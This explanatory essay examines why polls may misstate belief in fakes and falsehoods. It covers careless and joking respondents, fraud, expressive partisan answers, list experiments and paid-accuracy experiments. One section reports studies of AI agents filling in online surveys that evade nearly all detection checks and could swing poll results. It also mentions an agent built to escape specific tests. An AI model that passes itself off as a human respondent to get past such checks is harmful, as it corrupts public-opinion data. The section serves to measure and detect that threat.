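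Suppose a poll has 900 sincere respondents, 150 of them under 30, and 100 careless ones, half of whom say they are under 30. Nobody believes a certain fake, but the careless respondents all say they do. The poll would put belief in it at 10% overall, 25% among people under 30 and 6% among everyone else. A journalist could then wrongly report that young people are four times as likely to believe the fake.

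Something similar seems to have happened in Britain. In April 2025, the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report that used YouGov polls to argue that churchgoing was recovering. The share of people in England and Wales who said they attended at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the share apparently rose from 4% to 16%, as Fowle reported in *Premier Christianity*. The Bible Society withdrew the report in 2026 after YouGov found fraudulent responses in the 2024 data, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. NatCen, a British social research institute, reports in *No revival in sight* that church attendance in Britain is below its pre-pandemic level.

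The poll's large sample didn't protect it from fraudulent responses. YouGov had surveyed 13,146 adults in 2024, as Lamb reported for CNN, enough to reduce the margin of error on the 12% to about half a percentage point. YouGov's client, the Bible Society, couldn't have caught the problem either. It spent three months questioning the data but had no access to YouGov's fraud controls, according to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report*. Polls that track belief in fakes over time are also at risk, since a rise in fraud between two polls can look like a change in what the public believes, even if the pollster asks the same question.

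### Vague questions about political violence

Careless answers have also inflated estimates of support for political violence. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) examined surveys in which between 8% and 40% of Americans seemed to support such violence. One common question asked respondents how justified it was for their party to use violence to advance its political goals. Four of the five answers counted as support, and there was no "don't know" option. Sutton and Douglas criticised the British coronavirus survey for much the same faults.

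In one experiment, 31% of respondents failed a test of whether they were engaged with the survey. If that many people chose at random among five answers, four of which counted as support for violence, measured support would still be 0.31 × 0.8 = 24.8% even if nobody supported violence.

Westwood and colleagues ran four experiments with 4,904 respondents. They described a specific crime, such as an assault or a murder, rather than asking about "violence", which could mean anything from a minor fight to a coup. Respondents who could remember which state the crime had happened in counted as engaged. The experiments then asked whether the suspect was justified, with two possible answers, and whether respondents supported the suspect's actions, on a balanced scale with a neutral midpoint. The median estimate of support for violence was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in the earlier surveys. Careless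 answers had also made that support seem about four times as strongly related to other characteristics as it really was.

Part of the drop from 18.5% to 2.9% comes from the difference between the questions, not from correcting an error. A person can think that violence would be justified against a dictator and still condemn the murder in the story. Kalmoe and Mason, who devised the question about party goals, replied that violent views vary with the partisan context in both sets of data. Purely random clicking would not produce that pattern.

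A better sample doesn't necessarily produce a low figure. *Life events and change in support for political violence* reports that in a large, nationally representative survey, 32.8% of Americans in 2022 and 25.3% in 2023 thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of several political objectives. Like NewsGuard's index, that measure counts anyone who gives the alarming answer at least once. Follow-up questions can clarify what people mean. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence* (2025), from Ohio State's IDEA, describes a survey that used AI to ask such questions and found far fewer supporters than recent polls had. A pollster could also ask follow-up questions of people who say a fake video is real.

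### People who answer as a joke

Unlike careless respondents, who don't read the question, some people read it and pick the funniest or most provocative answer. Lopez and Hillygus (2018), in *Why So Serious*, called these people "survey trolls" and found that joking accounts for some of the belief in political rumours and conspiracy theories that surveys report. Joking is likely to distort results most for the most outlandish claims, since those offer the best joke. More people would therefore pretend to believe an absurd deepfake than a dull one.

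Attention checks do little to catch people who read the questions but answer them insincerely. Lopez (2022), in *Challenges To Measuring Public Opinion*, excluded everyone who failed such a check, yet some of the remaining 1,987 respondents admitted to answering humorously. Lopez had randomly asked some of them to promise to take the survey seriously, either by signing an initial or by ticking a box. Ticking the box slightly reduced the joking people later admitted to, but neither promise had much effect on most of the 11 conspiracy beliefs in the survey. Respondents may have sincerely held those beliefs, or the promises may have been too weak to stop people from joking.

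Another approach is to ask people whether they were joking. Kerr, Marques and Williams did this with 810 New Zealanders, as they explain in Open Forum's *Do 300,000 Kiwis really believe Canada is building an army*. At the end of the survey, 8.3% admitted to answering insincerely. The researchers had also invented a claim that the Canadian military was secretly breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries, and 7.2% said it was probably or definitely true. In total, 13.3% admitted to insincere answers, accepted the raccoon claim, or did both.

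Without that 13.3%, the share who thought governments were hiding the role of 5G mobile networks in spreading coronavirus fell from 6.5% (about 53 people) to 2.7% (about 19). The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, but it may be too low, because someone who joked about raccoons could still be sincere about 5G.

The two checks mostly caught different people. Only about 2% of respondents both endorsed the raccoon claim and admitted to joking, and roughly two thirds of those who endorsed it made no such admission. Some of them may have been joking when they answered that question too, while others may have clicked without reading or agreed out of habit.

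The researchers found that removing these people barely changed the relationships between conspiracy beliefs and other attitudes, such as seeing the world as dangerous. That differs from the fourfold exaggeration in the research on political violence, and from the false link between education and agreement that Cruz and colleagues traced to a poor panel. How much these respondents distort a relationship probably depends on whether they give false answers to both questions. A survey can be useful for studying why people believe something even if it is bad at measuring how many do.

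### AI systems that complete surveys

Some respondents may be AI systems. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI system could answer online surveys coherently and evade nearly all existing detection methods. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), adding 10 to 52 fake responses would have changed the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

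Those numbers are small because the race was close. Adding 52 believers to a poll of 1,500 people would raise a 20% result to only about 23%, but would double a 3% result.

Westwood showed what AI systems can do but did not measure how often people use them to answer surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure this on seven platforms. They first gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Rogan and Gladen's correction for people who fail by mistake lowers these rates to about 4% and 40%. The samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents per platform, and people who pasted in text may have failed some tests without having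 an AI system answer the whole survey.

An earlier study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific found much less. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data*. The flagged answers were so poor that Gordon suspects they came from old-fashioned automated scripts. Prolific paid for the study, which used the company's own detection tool. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, who may be more honest than most.

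Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that monitors its members for months. Gordon co-wrote the reply, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific, but the distinction is a good one. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI system built with full knowledge of their tests escaped detection but cost about $6 to run on a survey that paid $1. That cost would deter someone who wanted the reward, though perhaps not someone who wanted to change the result.

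For now, dishonest people are probably a bigger problem than AI systems. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in account details and advice on getting into paid surveys. Careless people tend to answer "yes", which can make belief in false claims look more common than it is, whereas an AI system with accurate information about the news may mark those claims "false" more reliably than the public does, which would make belief look rarer.

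Genuine respondents can also ask a chatbot for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove that they used AI. But someone who asks a chatbot whether a story is true and gives its answer isn't reporting a belief they held before the survey.

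### Testing the checks

Mercer compared three ways of removing bad respondents in a sample of 11,114 American adults from the same online marketplace that Hill and Roberts used in 2020. The first used four trap questions about things that almost nobody could truthfully claim, such as having visited the International Space Station (10% said they had) or using an invented social media platform called Fizzypress (6%). Mercer flagged anyone who answered "yes" to at least one, which was 18% of the sample. The second used a commercial service that screens people before a survey begins. The third required respondents to give a name and address that matched a national list of voters.

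| | No checks | Trap questions | Commercial screening | Voter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a nonsensical or irrelevant written answer, or one probably written by AI | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average advantage of listing an answer first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

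The fall from 7% to 1% overstates how well the trap questions work. They remove people for saying "yes", so those who remain are bound to say "yes" less often. The last row is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on saying "yes". Attentive people should give the same answers whichever option comes first, and the trap questions removed more than half, but not all, of the error from option order.

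Matching names to the voter list made the data worse because it mostly removed honest people. About half the sample declined to give their details, and only 3% of those who declined said "yes" to at least ten questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some dishonest respondents gave details, possibly someone else's, that matched a real voter. Mercer cites research showing that a simpler check, flagging people who finish too fast, as Talker Research does, misses most bogus respondents.

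Removing bogus respondents can make a survey's results less accurate. Before any checks, the sample split evenly between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, which Trump won by about two points. Harris led by three points after screening with the trap questions, and by six and seven points after the other methods. The sincere respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus ones had offset this by mostly saying they had voted for Trump. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, people who said "yes" to almost everything had mostly claimed to have voted for the winner, Joe Biden. Mercer suspects many of them name whoever won. Bogus answers therefore aren't always random, so a pollster can't correct for them by assuming they split evenly.

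### Probability panels and inattentive people

A probability panel prevents most fraud by not letting people sign themselves up. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, then the organisation's head of methods, estimates that someone with five fake accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and could make about $22. In Pew's earlier comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents said "yes" to at least ten of 16 questions, compared with 1% to 2% on probability panels.

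Probability panels have weaknesses too. For a survey of 1,165 Americans in July 2026, AP-NORC reported a cumulative response rate of 7.4%, which accounts for people who refused to join the panel or to take the survey. People who agree to both may be more trusting or more interested in public affairs than those who refuse, and weighting can't fully correct for that. AP-NORC also removed 83 interviews because respondents had rushed, skipped at least half the questions or given the same answer throughout.

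Removing inattentive respondents can bias research on fakes. People who invent identities to collect rewards don't belong in the sample, but bored people who skim the questions are real members of the public. They may also skim social media and so miss the clues that a video is fake. Some opt-in panels confirm respondents' identities, which keeps out impostors but doesn't ensure that respondents pay attention.

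Suppose 1,000 people watch an AI-made video. Of the 700 who pay attention to the survey, 10% think the video is real. The other 300 answer at random, so half of them say it is real, although only 30% think so. In total, 16% of the 1,000 are fooled. A pollster who keeps everyone will report 22%, which is six points too high, and one who removes the inattentive people will report 10%, which is six points too low.

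The pollster doesn't know what the inattentive people believe, so the true share could be anywhere from 7%, if none of them were fooled, to 37%, if all of them were. Westwood and colleagues used the same approach for political violence. With further assumptions, they estimated that support among engaged and disengaged people together was at most 6.86%, more than twice their median estimate of 2.9% but far below the earlier 18.5%. A pollster studying fakes could publish a similar range and narrow it by asking some of the inattentive people again, in a survey with only one or two questions.

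## Tests of whether people meant it when they said the 2020 election was stolen

Trap questions and identity checks won't catch expressive responding, because people who are honest about who they are and read every question can still give a false answer to support their party.

The best-known evidence comes from a survey about the size of inauguration crowds. In January 2017, the White House press secretary claimed that Donald Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much bigger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. For *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, Schaffner and Luks (2017) surveyed 1,388 American adults over the next two days. Everyone saw an unlabeled photograph of each crowd. Half had to match each photograph to its inauguration, and the other half had to say which photograph showed more people.

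| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inauguration is which? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photograph has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

People who had never seen the photographs could sincerely get the first question wrong, perhaps by assuming that their own candidate had drawn the bigger crowd, but anyone could answer the second by looking. Schaffner and Luks concluded that the Trump voters who chose the visibly smaller crowd were expressing support for Trump. Carelessness probably explains a few of these answers, since 2% to 3% of other people also got the question wrong, but it leaves about 12 percentage points unexplained.

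The share of Trump voters willing to give a false answer may have been higher than 15%. Only those who knew the emptier crowd was Trump's could choose it to support him. If the 41% who mixed up the photographs in the other half of the survey were sincerely mistaken, only about 59% of Trump voters knew which crowd was his, and a quarter of those gave the false answer.

Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the experiment about the inauguration crowd more than two years after the event and found the same pattern, but a smaller effect. The argument about the crowd was no longer current by then, which may be why fewer people used the question to show which side they supported.

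Most political falsehoods can't be tested this way, because people can sincerely believe them. After Trump lost the 2020 presidential election, many Republicans told pollsters that fraud had decided it. To find out whether they meant it, Graham and Yair ran four surveys between November 2020 and September 2021, reported in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (2022). The surveys used several methods, each intended to remove a different reason for giving an insincere answer.

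### Asking for honesty

The simplest method was to ask people to be honest. One group read a request to say what they believed to be true, regardless of their feelings about the people and events in the question. A second group read a stronger version, which added that researchers sometimes find that people choose answers they don't really believe to say something good or bad about those people and events. A third group read neither.

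All three groups then said whether Joe Biden had won only because of fraud or would have won either way. Graham and Yair scored the five possible answers from 0 (Biden would definitely have won either way) to 1 (definitely only because of fraud). Republicans averaged 0.40 with no request, 0.40 with the plain request and 0.42 with the stronger one. Given the margin of error, the plain request could have lowered the average by up to about 0.04, equivalent to 4% of Republicans moving from 1 to 0.

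### How a list experiment hides an answer

Some people may repeat their party's claim because rejecting it feels disloyal, even in an anonymous survey. A list experiment lets them reject it without telling anyone. Graham and Yair's worked like this:

1. A computer randomly gave each respondent a short list or a long list of statements.
2. The short list had four statements: that the respondent had voted, had not known where to vote, and had requested a postal ballot that never arrived, and that the Green Party had come close to winning.
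3. The long list had the same four statements and one more, that Biden had won only because of voter fraud.
4. Respondents said how many statements they agreed with, but not which ones.
5. Chance alone decided who got which list, so both groups should agree with the first four statements equally often. The difference between their average totals therefore estimates the share who agree with the fifth.

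The published counts average 1.17 for the short list and 1.46 for the long one, so about 28% of the whole sample agreed that fraud had decided the election. The estimate for Republicans was 52.7%, compared with 55.0% of Republicans in a separate group who were asked directly about the same statement.

A respondent who answers "0" or "5" reveals their view of every statement. To make those totals rare, Graham and Yair chose some statements that seldom apply to the same person, such as having voted and not knowing where to vote. As a result, 74% of the short-list group answered "1", which made "2" on the long list revealing too. That answer could in principle refer to any two statements, but nearly four in five of the people who gave it must have agreed with the fraud statement. Few respondents would have worked this out, though, and the method only requires them to feel that their answer is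 hidden.

Its bigger weakness is imprecision. The 2.3-point difference between the direct answers and the list estimate has a margin of error of about ten points, so insincere answers could account for as many as 12 of the 55 points.

Some respondents also seem to have been careless. About 8% of the short-list group agreed with three or four of the statements, which is an unlikely combination. People who pick a total at random will average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, so the list method counts half of them as believers. The direct question also counts half of the people who answer it at random as believers. Careless answers therefore don't bias the comparison between the two methods, but they can inflate both estimates.

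### Letting people vent, and letting them bet

People sometimes use a survey question to express an opinion it didn't ask about. A diner who enjoyed the food but hated the service may give the food a low rating if the survey asks only about the food. Similarly, Republicans might have said that fraud decided the election because they thought *some* fraud had occurred, or because they were unhappy that Biden had won.

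Before the main question, Graham and Yair gave one group a chance to say how much fraud there had been and another a chance to say whether electing Biden was the right decision for the country. Neither added question lowered Republicans' belief that fraud had decided the result.

In the last method, Graham and Yair had respondents bet on a prediction that events would soon settle. When people are paid for correct answers but don't trust the researcher to decide what is correct, they may give the answer they expect the researcher to want. A bet settled by events avoids this problem. In late November 2020, Trump's allies were saying that evidence of fraud would overturn the result. Respondents first predicted who would be president on 21 January 2021. They then chose between two tickets for a $100 prize draw, one that could win only if Trump was president that day and one that could win only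 if Biden was.

In July 2021 there was a rumour that new evidence of fraud would return Trump to office by the end of August. This time, Graham and Yair randomly chose who would make an ordinary prediction and who would choose a ticket, with a prize of $500. The table shows the results of all the tests for Republicans:

| Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for honesty (score from 0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
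| Stronger request for honesty (score) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| First asked how much fraud there was (score) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| First asked if electing Biden was right (score) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| List experiment (share agreeing) | 55.0% | 52.7% |
| Bet that Trump would stay in office | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| Bet that Trump would return to office | 14.9% | 14.5% |

Only the first bet made a clear difference. About a fifth of the Republicans who had predicted that Trump would stay in office changed their answer when they could win money. In July, respondents who had made an ordinary prediction then chose a ticket as well, and the share backing Trump fell slightly, from 14.9% to 13.8%.

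Graham and Yair concluded that nearly everyone who said fraud had decided the election appeared to believe it. The published version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), adds a third request for honesty and reaches the same conclusion.

The bets are weaker evidence of whether people meant it than the other tests, because they measure a prediction rather than the belief about fraud. A Republican could be certain that fraud had decided the election but doubt that any court would act on it. The stakes were also small. If one winner was drawn from everyone who took part, a ticket backing the right outcome was worth about ten cents in either survey, and some people would happily give that up to back Trump.

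### Sincere, careless or unsure

These tests can show that people weren't misrepresenting their beliefs, but they can't show that people held a belief in the first place. In July 2021, 7.6% of Democrats also predicted that Trump would return to office within weeks, and 8.3% did so when money was at stake. Party loyalty can't explain those answers. Some of these Democrats may have been pessimists, but many were probably answering carelessly, and people who answer carelessly will bet carelessly too. If Republicans were equally careless, about half of those who predicted Trump's return did not expect it, and the bet would not have revealed this.

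Careless answering matters much less for the main claim, that the election was stolen, because 55% of Republicans agreed with it when asked directly, compared with 8.6% of Democrats. The typical Democrat who blamed fraud in the first interview rejected the claim in the second.

Republicans were more consistent. Those who blamed fraud split about evenly between "definitely" and "probably". When interviewed again, those who had said "definitely" averaged 0.91 on the scale, close to complete certainty, and those who had said "probably" averaged 0.63. Confident belief in this claim was unusually stable. Republicans who had been certain of an earlier Trump claim, that millions of people voted illegally in 2016, averaged only 0.64 when asked again.

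About half the Republicans who said the 2020 election was stolen were convinced of it, and the rest thought it more likely than not. Stable answers don't prove sincerity, because a Republican who privately accepted that Biden had won could keep giving the same false answer out of party loyalty.

### Whether the tests could have missed insincere answers

Earlier experiments on political rumours produced similar results. *Telling the truth about believing the lies* (Berinsky, 2017) tested several ways of reducing expressive responding among Republicans asked whether Obama is a Muslim and among Democrats asked whether federal officials knew in advance about the attacks of 11 September 2001. None made a significant difference. Berinsky concluded that expressive responding was very rare, though slightly more common among Democrats.

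A sceptic can object that people who enjoy giving the loyal answer may keep giving it under all these methods. A request to be honest may not stop them, they can still add one to their total in a list experiment, and a ten-cent bet may not tempt them to change their answer. The photographs show that some people will give a false answer even when the truth is in front of them. If the methods don't work on such people, researchers won't detect them, however many there are.

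Researchers could check whether asking people to be honest reduces insincere answers by adding the request to the photograph question. If the share of Trump voters who say the emptier photograph shows more people fell sharply from 15%, the request's lack of effect on the fraud question would be stronger evidence that people meant their answers. If the share stayed at 15%, the lack of effect would be very little evidence of that.

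However, the methods work in different ways, so a person who answers insincerely under one might not do so under another. For example, someone who repeats the fraud claim to annoy the researcher has less reason to do so in a list experiment, where the researcher can't see the answer. Even with the photographs, 85% of Trump voters gave the correct answer at the height of the controversy.

Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, reviewed 12 articles on the subject, seven of which used payments for correct answers. They found no convincing evidence that insincerity explains a large part of the disagreement between parties about divisive facts, though they think it very likely explains some. They also criticize researchers for confusing partisan motives with insincerity. A person who believes something because it flatters their party is still answering sincerely when they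 say they believe it.

Some of the evidence for expressive responding suggests only that people like giving their political opinions, not that the opinions are insincere. In one study, 64% of respondents chose to answer five extra questions they could have skipped, and the share was nearly 80% among those expecting questions on partisan topics and rumours.

Malka and Adelman also argue that the party loyalty behind an insincere answer affects how people vote. They therefore question whether insincerity is good news for democracy, as some researchers had claimed on the grounds that partisans who secretly know the facts could use them when they vote. They cite an experiment in which everyone could earn money for correct answers to political questions. Answers from the two parties' supporters differed by about 5 points when each person's own answer decided the payment, but by about 13 points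 when a majority vote decided it. People seem freer to take sides when their own choice is unlikely to change the outcome, as in a real election.

This argument is persuasive about voting but less so about correcting false beliefs. Good evidence might change the mind of someone who sincerely thinks fraud decided an election, but someone who already knows it didn't would learn nothing from that evidence, even if both vote the same way.

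### Invented stories during a campaign

Researchers can also look for partisan answers by asking about placebo claims, which are false stories invented for the survey. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet interviewed a panel of Americans eight times during and after the 2020 campaign, according to Northwestern University's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share*. They made up pairs of plausible stories, one critical of Democrats and the other of Republicans, and asked people whether they had seen and believed them.

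If Democrats claim to have seen an invented anti-Republican story much more often than an invented anti-Democratic one, they are either answering to support their party or confusing the story with something similar. Most people did not claim to have seen or believed the invented stories that suited their side. The study concluded that expressive responding is fairly rare.

The questions about whether people had seen a story test sincerity better than the questions about whether it is true. A Democrat who has never heard an invented story about a Republican may find it plausible and sincerely say it is true, but is much less likely to be sincere in claiming to have seen it.

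Partisan bias grew as election day approached and quickly shrank afterwards. The researchers thought this happened because politics was more on people's minds, which led them to reason in their party's favour. This matters for polls about fakes because pollsters often run them just before elections. Scripps published its poll about AI adverts three weeks before the midterms, when partisan answers may have been unusually common.

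Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports on a study suggesting that Democrats and Republicans may also have sincerely held different views of the economy after the 2024 election.

### Partisan answers about fakes

None of these studies tested whether people mean what they say about AI-generated fakes. Graham and Yair warn that sincerity varies by topic, so we can't assume that nearly everyone who calls a fake real believes it, or that about one in seven partisans will lie, as with the photographs.

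A partisan could insincerely call a fake real or a real recording fake. Suppose an AI-made video shows a candidate pulling a child out of a river, and a genuine recording catches the same candidate insulting veterans. A loyal supporter might judge both correctly but tell a pollster that the video is real and the recording is fake. The pollster would then wrongly record that the supporter was fooled by the video and mistook the recording for a fake.

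Another supporter might sincerely give the same two answers because they believe the candidate is brave and would never insult a veteran. Signal detection can't tell these two supporters apart, because it uses only their answers. So a difference between parties in how they judge deepfakes is not evidence that either side is lying.

Researchers could adapt the tests described above to AI-generated fakes. The closest equivalent to the inauguration photographs would be a flattering fake video with a large "AI-generated" label on the screen. Researchers could ask whether the video has a label, which anyone paying attention can answer. Asking whether the video is real would not be enough, because people may distrust the label.

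A list experiment would also work. One group would watch four short clips, the other would watch the same four plus the fake, and everyone would say only how many they thought were real. The difference between the two groups' averages would estimate the share who thought the fake was real, as long as adding it didn't change how people judged the other clips. That condition is harder to meet with videos than with statements, because a bad fake can make the other clips look more convincing.

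Expressive responding is probably most common soon after a clip becomes famous, while party leaders are arguing about it, because people then know which answer helps their side. Many respondents won't know this about an obscure fake, so their mistakes are more likely to be sincere or careless.

Whether people answer surveys sincerely affects which rules would help. A label could correct someone who thinks a fake video is real, but a partisan who already knows it is fake would learn nothing new from the label and might share the video anyway.

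### The poll on "staged" shootings

NewsGuard's spring 2026 poll about attacks on Trump shows how hard partisan answers are to interpret. YouGov surveyed 1,000 American adults from 28 April to 4 May, starting three days after a gunman allegedly tried to storm the White House Correspondents' Dinner, which Trump was attending. *Dems living in fantasy world* (York, 2026) gives the wording of the poll's three statements, each of which describes an assassination attempt against Trump and ends with the words "was staged".

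These are the shares who answered "true":

| Event | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondents' dinner, April 2026 | 24% | 34% | 13% |
| Rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, July 2024 | 24% | 42% | 7% |
| Trump's golf club in Florida, September 2024 | 16% | 26% | 7% |

The statements don't mention AI, but answering "true" means dismissing a real event as fake, much as a partisan might dismiss a genuine recording. Elena Moore of NPR (2026) points out that many people witnessed the events in Butler and Washington, and that a Senate committee investigated the Butler shooting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 24% of adults "believe" the attack at the dinner was fake. NewsGuard's Sofia Rubinson attributed the results to distrust of the government and the press. Both interpretations assume respondents meant what they said, but neither outlet mentions testing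 this.

Republicans have little reason to accuse Trump of staging an attack, so their 7% for Butler is a rough estimate of how many people would answer "true" without hostility to Trump. The figure for Democrats was 35 points higher. Some Democrats may distrust Trump enough to find the accusation plausible, while others may have used the question to insult a president they dislike.

Hostility to Trump alone is unlikely to explain all the Democrats' answers. Someone who only wanted to attack him could have used any of the three statements equally well, yet 42% of Democrats said the Butler shooting was staged and only 26% said this of the attempt at the golf club. Many Democrats evidently distinguished between the events, although some may have chosen the accusation that sounded most believable.

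According to Mediaite's *A Quarter of Americans and 34% of Democrats Believe the WHCD Shooting* (2026), 21% of Democrats said all three attacks were staged. They could include people expressing hostility, people who deeply distrust Trump and people who clicked "true" every time. Reversing some of the statements would help identify the last group but wouldn't distinguish the first two from each other.

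NewsGuard could ask a random half of its respondents to answer honestly, but it would need a much bigger sample. The published breakdown implies that the poll included only about 300 Democrats. If the request reduced the share calling the Butler shooting staged from 42% to 34%, NewsGuard would need about 570 Democrats in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. That is 1,140 in total, nearly four times as many as it had. A list experiment would need even more, since Graham and Yair's had a margin of error of ten points with 2,064 Republicans.

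## Experiments that pay people for correct answers

People who answer out of party loyalty, or without much thought, may answer differently if a correct answer earns them money. Researchers usually offer a small bonus to a random part of the sample, so that the paid and unpaid groups differ only in the offer. If the paid group answers differently, some unpaid respondents either knew better than they said or didn't try hard enough to work out the answer. If the answers stay the same, people probably couldn't tell what was true and were already giving their best answer. Unchanged answers are weaker evidence than changed ones, because the bonus may be too small to matter and careless respondents may not read the offer.

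### Payments and partisan gaps

In 1988, an American survey asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better under Ronald Reagan, a Republican president, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether people really believe such answers. They ran two surveys on a probability panel, in 2004 and 2008, when the Republican George W. Bush was president.

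Each survey asked five factual questions, on subjects such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. Some respondents earned $1 per correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. Another group in 2008 got no money but read that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Errors that made the economy look better generally suited Republicans, and errors that made it look worse suited Democrats. The bias in the table is the share of errors that suited the respondent's party minus the share that didn't.

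| Answer | Unpaid, both years | Paid, both years | Unpaid, 2008 | Paid, 2008 | Appeal, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, suits own party | 39.6% | 34.8% | 38.3% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| Correct | 32.3% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 35.7% | 33.5% |
| Wrong, doesn't suit own party | 28.1% | 28.7% | 28.4% | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Bias (points) | 11.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Payment cut the bias by 5.4 points, or nearly half, but the margin of error is about five points, so the true effect could be tiny or twice as large. The free appeal reduced bias about as much as paying $2 a question did, but it hardly changed the share of correct answers. Bias fell because more people gave wrong answers that didn't suit their party, so these respondents can't have been hiding much knowledge. More likely, many were guessing and stopped guessing in their party's favour.

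Neither method made any difference to people who knew little about politics, perhaps because they had no better answer to give. Both seemed to work about half as well when the questions mentioned Bush, although that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, payment may have less effect in polls about political deepfakes, because those polls nearly always have to name a politician.

### Paying people to say "don't know"

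*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) describes similar experiments, run in an opt-in academic survey in 2008 and on Mechanical Turk in 2012. Prior and colleagues report that small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. In the 2012 experiment, the gap shrank further when people could also earn money by answering "don't know". Bullock and colleagues concluded that the apparent gulf between the parties "may be more illusory than real", and that Americans often recognise how little they know.

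An invented example shows why the second payment matters. A survey asks a Democrat whether crime rose or fell under a Republican president. She gets 10 cents' worth of satisfaction from saying that it rose. A correct answer pays $1. If she thinks the probability that crime rose is *p*, answering "rose" is worth 100*p* + 10 cents to her on average, and answering "fell" is worth 100(1 − *p*) cents.

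| Her *p* | Value of "rose" | Value of "fell" | Best reply if only correct answers pay | Best reply if "don't know" also pays 70 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 cents | 10 cents | "Rose" | "Rose" |
| 65% | 75 cents | 35 cents | "Rose" | "Rose" |
| 50% | 60 cents | 50 cents | "Rose" | "Don't know" |
| 40% | 50 cents | 60 cents | "Fell" | "Don't know" |
| 10% | 20 cents | 90 cents | "Fell" | "Fell" |

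Without payment, a partisan respondent gives her party's answer whatever she believes. A payment for correct answers changes her reply if she thinks her party's answer is probably wrong. If she has no idea, she still gives her party's answer, because no other answer seems more likely to earn the payment. She stops only if "don't know" also earns a payment.

The payment for "don't know" determines how sure people have to be before they answer. In a question with two options, somebody with no party loyalty should take the 70 cents unless they are more than 70% sure. If "don't know" paid less than 50 cents, they should always pick an answer. A pollster could therefore lower a headline estimate of belief in a fake by paying more for "don't know". Cautious people may prefer a guaranteed 70 cents when they are 80% sure, so some of the extra shrinkage in the second experiment could reflect caution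 instead of ignorance.

### True and false headlines

News headlines are closer to AI-generated fakes than questions about the economy are. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, used headlines in four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged 16 political headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Eight were true and eight false, and half of each set appealed more to Democrats and half to Republicans. Members of the paid group earned 50 cents for getting at least 13 right and $1 for at least 15.

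In the first experiment, payment raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0. Unpaid participants accepted 1.9 more headlines that suited their own side than that suited the other. Payment reduced that difference by 31%, to 1.3, and the later experiments had similar results.

The improvement came from true headlines. When paid, people accepted 52% of true headlines that favoured the other party, up from 38%. Payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines across all four experiments. Most polls about fakes ask only about false items, so this result suggests that paying respondents might barely change the polls' main estimates. However, the bonus was hard to win. Someone who was right 65% of the time, the average without payment, had only about a one-in-seven chance of earning anything.

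Rathje and colleagues also report that payment closed about half the gap in accuracy between conservatives and liberals. They compared paid conservatives, who got 10.1 right, with unpaid liberals, who got 10.9. But payment also raised liberals' scores, by about half a point as implied by the published effect sizes. If both groups were paid, the gap would be only about a fifth smaller than if neither were.

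People may have seen some of those headlines before, or read a fact-check. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, wanted claims that nobody would recognise. They summarised 20 politically charged findings from academic journals in tweet-length messages, and altered half of the messages to contradict the research. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for each correct judgement and lost 10 cents for each mistake. In another, the stake was $1.50.

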